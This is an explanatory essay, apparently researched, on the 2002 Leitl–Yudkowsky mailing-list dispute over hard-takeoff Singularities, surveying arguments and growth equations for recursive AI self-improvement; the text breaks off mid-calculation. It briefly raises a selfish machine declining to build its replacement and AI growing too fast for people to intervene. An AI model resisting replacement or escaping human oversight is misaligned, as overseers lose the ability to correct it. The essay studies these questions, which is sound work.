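# Whether a Hard-Edged Singularity Would Occur Naturally, and Whether Anyone Should Try to Cause One

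## What is a hard-edged Singularity, and how did the dispute about causing one arise?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow or steer. A hard-edged Singularity is one that starts suddenly and runs its course before people can adapt. In June 2002, Eugen Leitl and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two members of an internet mailing list, argued about whether such an event would occur naturally and whether anyone should try to cause one. Nobody knows whether a hard-edged Singularity will occur naturally, Leitl wrote, so please don't cause one merely because it can be done. He based an ethical request on a factual claim about AI, and perhaps the claim supports the request less than his "so" implies.

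### The vocabulary

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the idea of a singularity to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam reported in 1958. They had discussed technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Bostrom finds a narrower claim, about machines rather than technology in general, first clearly stated by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good's claim was that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. The novelist Vernor Vinge then popularized the word "singularity". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge emphasized how little anyone could foresee, and described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque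 wall across the future". He expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after.

People often use three different terms here as if they meant the same thing. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of that process, an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. The Singularity is the condition the world would be in if machines left people behind in this way. Recursive self-improvement does not have to lead to an explosion. If an AI helps its makers build a slightly better successor, and that successor takes another two years to help build the next one, AI is improving recursively, but people might barely notice.

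A hard-edged Singularity is also called a "hard takeoff". A soft takeoff also ends with superhuman AI, but slowly enough for people and institutions to respond along the way. Leitl thought of a takeoff's hardness as a matter of degree. In *Post Singularity Earth*, a message sent a few weeks before the dispute, Leitl (2002) hoped "to dull the edge" so that more people could come through, and thought the transition might be very smooth if the edge were soft enough.

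Listeners can no longer tell from the word "Singularity" alone which of these a speaker means. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, while describing it as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point, so he was not referring to a hard-edged Singularity.

### What makes an edge hard

Even the narrower term "hard-edged Singularity" combines high speed, an abrupt start at a threshold, and growth that needs no further human input. Leitl's messages mention all three, usually together, so readers can easily mistake them for one property.

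Speed is the plainest feature of a hard-edged Singularity. Leitl expected that growth might be slow at first and then "lightning quick after some setup time". Quick here means quick compared with human beings, who need months to pass a law and decades to raise a generation.

The threshold is a separate idea, which Leitl described in terms from nuclear physics, writing of AI going "critical" and of a "supercritical" seed. In a lump of uranium below the critical mass, each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average, and the reaction dies away. Above the critical mass, each sets off more than one and the reaction grows, so a small change in the lump can turn a dying reaction into a growing one. Leitl (2002), in *RE: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, put the critical point for AI at human-level, all-purpose AI, and thought AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal "rather safe".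 If he was right, decades of harmless progress would be little evidence that the next step was safe.

In a runaway loop, people do none of the work, so they cannot stop the growth by refusing to work. Leitl also thought that past a certain point all two-way exchange between people and machines would cease, partly because the machines would run so much faster and partly because they would gain nothing from talking.

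Any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable, with no human help. Capability then doubles in a little over seven generations. If a generation takes a day, the doubling takes about a week, which is a hard takeoff. If a generation takes a year, the same self-sustaining process doubles capability about every seven years, which is slower than computer hardware improved for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Progress could also become extremely fast with people involved throughout, so long as each person directed enough machines. Or it could speed up smoothly, with no identifiable threshold, and still end up too fast to follow. Someone who says that a hard-edged Singularity will or won't happen may therefore mean any of several things, and evidence about one of them, such as a measured speed-up in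 research, doesn't settle the others.

### The list and the two men

The argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum run by the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow had founded in 1992. The list attracted transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human capacities and lifespan. Bostrom, who was part of that world, considers the list perhaps the most important thing the institute did. He says that the quality of the postings varied, but that the best conversations were well ahead of what had appeared in books and journals. The Extropian outlook was at first somewhat libertarian and included "spontaneous order" among its principles, so a member who proposed restrictions on research could not count on support.

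The Extropians list had already discussed the subject before 2002. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good and Leitl, to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did so, and that the discussion then moved to the list for two weeks in September. These discussions produced nothing close to a consensus. In 2005 Bostrom still reported that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected that AI would never bring any very sudden and dramatic change.

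Leitl is a German cryobiologist and computer scientist who, according to a biography by the Brain Preservation Foundation, worked from 1998 to 2000 as a chemical technologist at 21st Century Medicine / Critical Care Research. In *Revolting AI*, Leitl (2002) called AI inevitable in the long run. He objected only to building a supercritical seed while people remained so vulnerable because they thought slowly, were made of flesh, and depended on a fragile natural ecology. He called this period the vulnerability window and wanted people to get through it first, partly through uploading, the still hypothetical transfer of human minds to computers.

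Yudkowsky was 22 and a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its mission, according to tax forms quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The self-improving AI he had in mind was a seed AI, designed to understand and rewrite itself until it exceeded human intelligence. He explained the capitalised term "Friendly" in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which discusses what design would make such a mind benevolent. The hope was that it would acquire good moral judgement and keep it while it grew.

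Leitl was asking Yudkowsky to give up his job, though the request reads like a general plea to the human race. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced in 2001 that donations to the institute were tax-deductible, and gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level. His *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) had proposed an institution for this purpose, and a later note on it explained that a private research team would now design the seed. In Leitl's terms, this was, at least on paper, a plan to precipitate a Singularity.

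### The exchange of 8 and 9 June 2002

On the morning of 8 June, Leitl argued with another member, Lee Corbin, who welcomed attempts to build friendliness into AI because he thought someone somewhere would build an AI regardless. Leitl answered that setting off a hard-edged Singularity on purpose was "dangerously irresponsible". He also rejected the premise that someone would certainly do it, saying that this meant claiming a probability of one over the whole vulnerability window and assuming that nobody could intervene. He believed neither.

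Yudkowsky joined in about an hour later. Leitl had complained that a very small group would write its own idea of consensus into a runaway AI and so impose it on everybody. Yudkowsky replied that this got the project backwards, since Friendly AI was supposed to solve the problem of how a team could build such an AI without exerting undue influence over humanity's future. Leitl had also once sketched a scenario in which a few uploaded people would upload millions more before the Singularity began, which Yudkowsky dismissed as far too hard. He added that even on Leitl's view there was some chance that events would involve a seed AI, in which case Leitl should want the theory of Friendliness to be as advanced as possible.

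Leitl (2002) replied on the mailing list that afternoon, in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, that "we don't know whether a hard edged Singularity will occur naturally" and asked Yudkowsky not to precipitate one "just because we can". This was the first of three numbered points, and the other two were about the upload scenario. In the same message, he said that he liked AI just fine but disliked superhuman AI in a runaway loop, with people trapped outside it as observers.

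Yudkowsky replied within the hour, "A hard edged Singularity will occur naturally." His reason was that smarter intelligence leads to still smarter intelligence, and that positive feedback loops tend to focus on their centres. He also said that Leitl had agreed with him about this several times, and asked whether Leitl was now taking it back.

The next morning Leitl repeated that nobody knew, and said there had never been an official agreement. He granted that a hard-edged Singularity was feasible in principle but declined to estimate its probability. He thought that if one did occur, people would have considerable influence over when it began and how fast it went in its early stages.

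Some of the earlier agreement may have taken place off the list, but one older message bears on who was right about it. In *Keeping AI at bay*, Leitl (2001) wrote that there were reasons to suspect that AI would be easier to build than an upload and would emerge "relatively explosively". He reasoned that hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could learn to use it, so idle capacity was piling up. This sounds much closer to Yudkowsky's view than Leitl's position in June 2002 does. But Leitl could suspect this without claiming to know it, so he could hold his later position without retracting the earlier one.

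Later on 9 June the programmer Hal Finney, a regular on the list, objected that both men seemed to accept that AI would make significant progress fairly soon, though there was little evidence for this. He cited the troubles of Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and noted that as far as he knew no mainstream AI researchers had endorsed Yudkowsky's blueprint. His assessment seems fair for 2002. The progress took most of two decades to arrive, and it came through training large neural networks, which neither man had proposed in the thread.

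Yudkowsky's last long message that day restated the feedback argument even more briefly: "Smart minds build smarter minds." He asked whether Leitl disputed this. Most of the message, though, is about his view that the future held either a successful Singularity or human extinction, and his demand that Leitl describe a concrete alternative. Others took sides, among them Michael Roy Ames (2002), who thought it impossible to curtail experiments that anyone could run on millions of computers around the world. On 13 June Leitl (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, declared the discussion "not over, but on hold". Another member had sided with Yudkowsky, doubting that anyone could slow such research for long enough. Leitl answered that he estimated the risk differently, without giving a number, and listed measures that he thought would reduce the danger without guaranteeing anything: making vendors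 liable for insecure systems, breaking up monopolies, tracking hardware purchases and competent AI researchers, and holding dangerous research to strict containment rules.

### Two questions inside "naturally"

The two answers in the thread barely address each other, partly because the men used the word "naturally" to mean different things.

Leitl's sentence contrasts a Singularity that occurs naturally with one that someone precipitates. In that sense, a Singularity occurs naturally if it starts as a by-product of ordinary research and competition, without anyone aiming at it. Yudkowsky's stated reason, that "smart minds build smarter minds", is about whether the feedback runs away once it has started. An avalanche can likewise need a trigger, since snow that would keep going by itself once it moved may lie on a steep slope all winter unless a skier crosses it. Leitl could therefore have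 accepted Yudkowsky's reason in full and still said that nobody knew whether a Singularity would occur naturally.

Conversely, ordinary competition might well produce AI that does AI research without anyone intending an intelligence explosion, and the feedback might then be too weak to cause one.

Corbin's "someone somewhere will do this" raises another possibility, that a rival project will cause a Singularity on purpose. That Singularity would not have occurred naturally in Leitl's sense, but it may be just as unavoidable for everyone outside the project. Other cases are harder to classify. A company that automates its own AI research to get better products sooner is not trying to start an intelligence explosion, but it is doing more or less what someone trying to start one would do. The distinction between causing a Singularity accidentally and deliberately seemed clearer in 2002, when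 the disputed project belonged to an institute that openly intended to cause one.

These answers matter for the ethics because they determine what a person who tries to cause a Singularity would be responsible for. If the feedback never runs away, no Singularity can be caused, and the attempt is ordinary research. If it runs away only when someone aims for that, whoever launches it has caused an event that would not otherwise have happened. If it would run away anyway, a deliberate launch changes only when it happens, who does it and how carefully, so the launch has to be judged against the Singularity that would have happened without it.

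## Why would machines that improve machines produce a sudden explosion?

Yudkowsky expected a hard-edged Singularity because smart minds build smarter minds. In his last long message to Leitl he added that the Singularity "wants to be a hard takeoff". The argument behind this was already more than forty years old, and it contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that machines able to design machines would keep improving. The second is that they would improve suddenly, which requires extra assumptions that vary from writer to writer.

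### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He later noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so Good (1962) suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The version of the argument that people still quote dates from 1965 and appeared in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It starts from the point that designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first machine to far surpass "any man" at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

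In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left out. He explains that a machine better than people at design can design something better than the best machine people could design. If people designed that machine, it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

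But a sequence of tiny or slow improvements isn't an explosion. Good's comparison with "any man" also leaves a gap, because a machine that outdoes every researcher individually might still design more slowly than all the world's researchers working together, unless it is very fast or there are many copies of it.

### The proportionality assumption

Chalmers rebuilds the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, although he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the last one.

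The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people build the AI with a method they can extend. Chalmers points out that having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method to produce greater intelligence. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machines build successors 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, each later generation improves on the last by at least 10 per cent, and after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If instead the 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then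 2.5 per cent, and so on, each generation still builds a smarter one, but the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the first.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This makes his claim much easier to defend, but he offers little direct evidence for it. He thinks a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and points out that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

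In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this example proves very little because it is a single observation from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis may still be true, but this example doesn't show that it is.

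Chalmers qualifies all his premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. Chalmers considers motives the likeliest defeater: people might not want to build AI+, or AI+ might not want successors, as Good had worried in 1962. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also puts disinclination first, though he doesn't think it very likely. So even if Chalmers's argument is sound, whether a Singularity would occur naturally, in Leitl's sense, depends partly on whether anybody would decline to go on.

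### Where the speed comes from

Chalmers concludes from these premises that a superintelligence would arise, but they don't establish when. To argue that it would arise quickly, he adds that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

A related argument relies only on faster hardware. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that chip designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth takes three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

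Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the designers don't have to become any smarter. But two years of their work must keep producing a doubling, however advanced chips already are. Design must also be the only slow part of making a chip. Thorstad points out that someone also has to mine the materials, build the plants and generate the electricity, and faster thinking by an architect doesn't make a factory quicker to build. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, but he later stopped endorsing that date and the argument from hardware trends.

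By 2002 his hopes lay with a seed AI that would rewrite its own code. Such a program would not need factories to improve itself, and its generation time could plausibly be very short. His argument no longer relied on an assumption about chips, but it now assumed that the program would keep finding large improvements to its code while running on the same hardware.

In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Robin Hanson observed that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Hal Finney answered that there might have been too little computing power to matter yet, and that this could change once computers had far more processing power than all human brains together. Hanson replied that even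 if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for the scenario Vinge described.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combines the two sources of speed in one ratio. The rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to get one more unit of intelligence. The ratio is true more or less by definition, so whether growth becomes explosive depends on how its two parts change. At first people supply all the effort. Later the machine contributes to its own design, and it contributes more as it gets smarter.

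That alone is not enough to produce the sudden growth Bostrom has in mind. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential and could be quite slow. Bostrom therefore considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, so that each step is easier than the last. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

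Bostrom based his claim of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity every couple of years. If roughly constant effort had produced those doublings, each new unit of capacity must have been getting easier to add. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital. He also doubts that hardware capacity is a good stand-in for intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

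Bostrom had other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For instance, programmers might be one insight away from superintelligence, or a machine might suddenly learn to read well enough to absorb everything in a great library. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) disputes these reasons. It argues that before a machine can read like a ten-year-old, an earlier one will read like a six-year-old, and its makers will already have let it read the internet. Companies did roughly this when they trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still poor readers, so later systems had no great store of unused text to absorb.

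### Many small insights

Hanson's main objection is about how innovation happens. In 1998 he argued that AI progress so far suggested the importance of "lots of little insights", which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if people needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson asked why it would rise that much. He granted that machines able to pass on what they learned might improve faster, all else being equal, but said the dispute was over how much faster and whether all else was equal.

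Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again on their blogs in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

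Hanson thought that something close to UberTool had existed. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much. They had the big ideas, but useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

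Yudkowsky answered that the loop had been too weak. He emphasized "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. A computer mouse makes an engineer more productive but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, which does most of the designing. Hanson said he was not sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

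Engelbart's failure is good evidence that tools can help people improve tools without causing runaway improvement. It is much weaker evidence about tools that do the designing themselves, which nobody had in 1968.

Hanson's objection is also more about who would be involved in an explosion than how fast it would be. Hutter reports Hanson's view that, if superhuman machines bring a change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the economy could double every month or even every week. In the industrial era it has doubled about every fifteen years. People living through weekly doublings would surely call that a hard edge. Hanson doubts that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. If he is right, the thousands of small insights would have to come from the whole economy, so Leitl had less reason to worry about a small institute in particular, though the economy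 might still have a Singularity without the institute's help.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that an explosion requires growth to stay fast until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a fast start doesn't guarantee that. He gives the example of world population, which had been growing faster and faster when a 1960 study calculated that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. It is now 2026, and demographers expect the population to level off this century.

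Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

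Believers have a good reply to this, and Thorstad supplies most of it in a footnote. Diminishing productivity means that a fixed amount of research yields less and less progress, but it doesn't determine how much research machines would do. If the amount of research grows faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates anyway, and whether that would happen is an empirical question. Thorstad also concedes that harder ideas may not much impede a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth through many orders of magnitude. A burst that squeezed ten years of AI progress into one would fall far short of what he calls the singularity hypothesis, but most legislatures would probably not have time to pass a law about it before it ended.

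Much the same goes for his argument about bottlenecks. Suppose that a research project takes a hundred days, and that AI can reduce ninety of them to almost nothing but can't shorten the other ten. The project still takes ten days, so AI makes research at most ten times faster, however capable it becomes. This limit counts against infinite growth, but it might not have reassured Leitl.

He also demands strong evidence because the claim is so extraordinary. This seems fair for sustained growth towards infinity, but less so for a shorter burst, which requires far weaker assumptions.

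### Faster or smarter?

Hutter accepts that something might explode but asks whether it would be intelligence. He imagines a society of minds running inside a computer. If the computer runs both the minds and their surroundings twice as fast, the inhabitants notice no difference. People outside see the activity accelerate until they can't follow it, and eventually it may look to them like random noise. In that case neither group observes an intelligence explosion, though the speed explosion is real.

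Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power is fixed, even if the algorithms improve. If he were right, there could be no software intelligence explosion, but he says only that this seems likely and gives almost no argument for it.

Chalmers takes up Hutter's question in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his original paper. He thinks that people inside such a world would probably notice, because some things around them would not have sped up and because better algorithms would change the kind of thinking they could do. He also argues that speed alone might be nearly enough. A being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if it never had a thought that a human genius couldn't have had. This seems to settle the point for the 2002 dispute, because Leitl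 feared that people would be unable to keep up or intervene, and a mind doesn't have to be wiser than people to be too fast for them.

Hutter also raises the possibility that intelligence has a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than the best strategy, which a child can learn. Chess has a best strategy too, although no computer in this universe is likely to compute it. Perhaps the world as a whole also has a best strategy, and people are already fairly close to it. Hutter doubts this but says he can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the limit.

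Chess also shows how much depends on the scale. A program's skill might rise steadily from zero to one, where one is perfect play. Hutter notes that if we measured the same program by one divided by its remaining distance from perfection, its score would shoot up to infinity, though its play would be no different. Critics' arguments depend on the scale too. Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, and he cites chess ratings as one example. But chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points means roughly ten times the odds against the same opponent, so a program that gains points steadily is multiplying its odds of winning.

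Intelligence may not be a single thing that can be measured. Computers took over arithmetic, then bookkeeping, then typesetting, and each of these skills improved explosively for a time without any machine becoming intelligent in general. But general-purpose language models now do many jobs that used to need their own programs, which counts against the expectation that specialized machines would always beat a generalist in an economy that runs on specialization.

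Chalmers's argument applies equally well to any ability that helps a system create successors with more of it, even if that ability isn't general intelligence. Programming is an obvious candidate. But he admits that people care about an explosion in programming mainly because other abilities might come with it, such as the ability to do science or wage war, and that it's an open question how closely these are connected.

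### A softer course

Tomasik questions whether anything special happens when a machine becomes able to improve itself. The world economy already feeds on its own output, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers, without causing a sudden explosion. He argues that, if anything, AI should improve fastest while people are still much smarter than it is, because they understand its code and can use their own far superior intelligence as a model. Once a machine has caught up with its makers, it has nobody left to copy, like a company that has caught up with the market leader.

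He expects AI to arrive in small steps that spread quickly, because companies sell partly finished systems as soon as anybody will pay for them. Society would then go through many upheavals before any machine matched people at everything, and it would have AI tools of nearly human ability to help it respond. So far this has been a good forecast.

But Tomasik grants that digital minds have two large advantages: they are fast and easy to copy. A human-level AI that thought ten thousand times faster than a person would do the work of ten thousand engineers, provided the work could be divided efficiently. He thinks there will be more AI developers than that by then, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until it had outgrown them all. He notes Hanson's caveat that faster minds might produce a single jump in output instead of permanently faster growth, but concedes that a single jump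 could upset the balance of power between people and machines.

Tomasik uses "soft takeoff" to mean one that transforms society as a whole, rather than one in which a single project leaves everybody else behind. He says that even in a soft takeoff, people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking. Someone who cares mainly about whether people can adapt would therefore call some of his soft takeoffs hard. In September 1998 Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff spread over many small systems as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

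Any growth that looks exponential must eventually level off because matter and energy are finite, but that doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. If growth levels off only after machines have far surpassed human ability, people will already have lived through the period of rapid change.

### A teaching explosion

During a discussion of Chalmers's argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that it might apply to teaching. Chalmers wrote this up as a parody of Good, in which we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

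Good teachers train other good teachers, but nobody expects an explosion in teaching ability. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and a human brain can only learn so much. Anyone defending I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has to reply that designing AI is different. It may well be, since software doesn't have to fit inside a skull. But that depends on how strong the feedback is in AI design, which reasoning about smart minds in general can't establish.

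Chalmers himself suspected that the case for a singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. Of their 26 papers, about four wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it.

AI researchers have been similarly undecided. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about a version of the argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at between 41 and 60 per cent, and the answer had hardly changed since 2016. These are opinions, and a better answer would require measuring how much improvement each round of AI research yields and how long a round takes. In 2002 there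 was no such loop to measure, so Leitl's "we don't know" was the better answer to how strong the feedback would be.

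## What kind of feedback gives runaway growth, and what kind does not?

Smart minds building smarter minds could lead to runaway growth, as Yudkowsky expected, or to progress that slows every year. The outcome depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one and how long each improvement takes. School algebra is enough to tell most of the cases apart.

### The exponent

Let A stand for how good AI is at AI research, and suppose that AI does all the work. The simplest useful assumption is that the speed of improvement depends only on how good the AI already is:

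dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is how much A rises per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback.

If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly improvement. A then grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If p is 0.5, doubling A makes the yearly improvement only about 1.4 times as large, so the percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. This is not an explosion, even though A rises for ever and each machine builds a better one.

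If p is 2, doubling A makes the yearly improvement four times as large, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first doubling takes one year, the whole series takes two. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity, which only means that the curve becomes vertical there.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. While people produce the knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. Once computers produce it, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought this much too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links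 between knowledge and speed. Speed proportional to knowledge gave exponential growth, but speed proportional to the square of knowledge again gave a singularity. He concluded that the boundary for runaway growth lay somewhere between the two.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity, so the boundary of runaway growth lies at exponential growth, where p is exactly 1. As p gets closer to 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it still occurs as long as p is above 1. This is because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

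Economists call p an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same three cases and call growth with p above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration. They add that p could rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, which would produce a spurt of accelerating growth but no singularity.

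### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can read p off directly, but an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 breaks it into parts that people can try to measure:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as A rises.

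With a fixed number of researchers, only the last factor changes. Its exponent is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential and there is no explosion. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially only because the number of researchers did too.

AI changes this because better AI software amounts to more researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power. Then the research labour is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

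dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, everything before the last factor is constant, so this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β.

So p is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. In Jones's model, when research labour grows steadily, each doubling of labour brings r doublings of efficiency. With fixed chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles AI labour. Each doubling of labour therefore leads to more than one further doubling if r is above 1, and less than one if r is below 1.

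Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent here called p, while most other writers on the subject use r for the ratio. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 together but otherwise differ, since p − 1 equals β × (r − 1). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.25 and p is 1.1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is still 1.25, but p is 1.2, and the singularity comes in half the time. An estimate of r can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon a singularity would come.

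AI could also improve things other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. For growth to run away, the combined strength of these feedback loops has to overcome diminishing returns, so loops that are each too weak alone might still cause runaway growth together. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

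### How soon, and after how much progress

Call the initial growth rate g. For p above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity after a time

T = 1 / ((p − 1) × g)

If g is 1.1 a year, a rate at which efficiency roughly triples each year, then T is about 9 years when p is 1.1. The first doubling takes a little over seven months, and each later one takes 93 per cent as long as the one before. When p is 1.45, T is only about 2 years, because each doubling takes 73 per cent as long as the last.

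The assumed growth rate seems reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This gives a g of about 0.94, which would move the two dates to roughly 11 and 2.4 years.

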